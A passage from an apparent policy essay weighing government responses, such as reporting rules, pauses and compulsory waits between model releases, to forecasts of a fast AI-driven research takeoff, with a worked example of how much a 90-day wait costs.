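Erdil puts the chance of a software-driven explosion in the next three years at only 10–20%. If he is right, governments that act on the AI 2027 forecasts will probably be preparing for something that doesn't happen in that time, and how much harm this does depends on the policies they choose. Reporting rules would take up some staff time at the companies and would show whether the forecasts were wrong. A pause would delay any benefits from AI, which Amodei thinks could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. It could even make the eventual takeoff faster if companies were still allowed to buy chips.

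Compulsory waits have the advantage that they delay research only slightly when the feedback loop is weak. Suppose a new model would make research 20% faster than the previous one did. Over a 90-day wait, the older model does what the new one would have done in 75 days, so the company loses 15 days. If the new model would make research five times as fast, the company loses 72 days. A wait therefore slows progress most when the loop is strong, which is the situation that worries its supporters, and governments don't have to know in advance how strong the loop will be.

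Governments could also prepare a pause now and impose it only if the evidence became strong enough, as Chan and colleagues suggest for emergency measures generally. This would avoid most of the harm from pausing if the forecasts were wrong, but the evidence may come too late. Anthropic told investors that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. METR's assessment took about 12 weeks from start to publication, more than a quarter of a ten-month takeoff.
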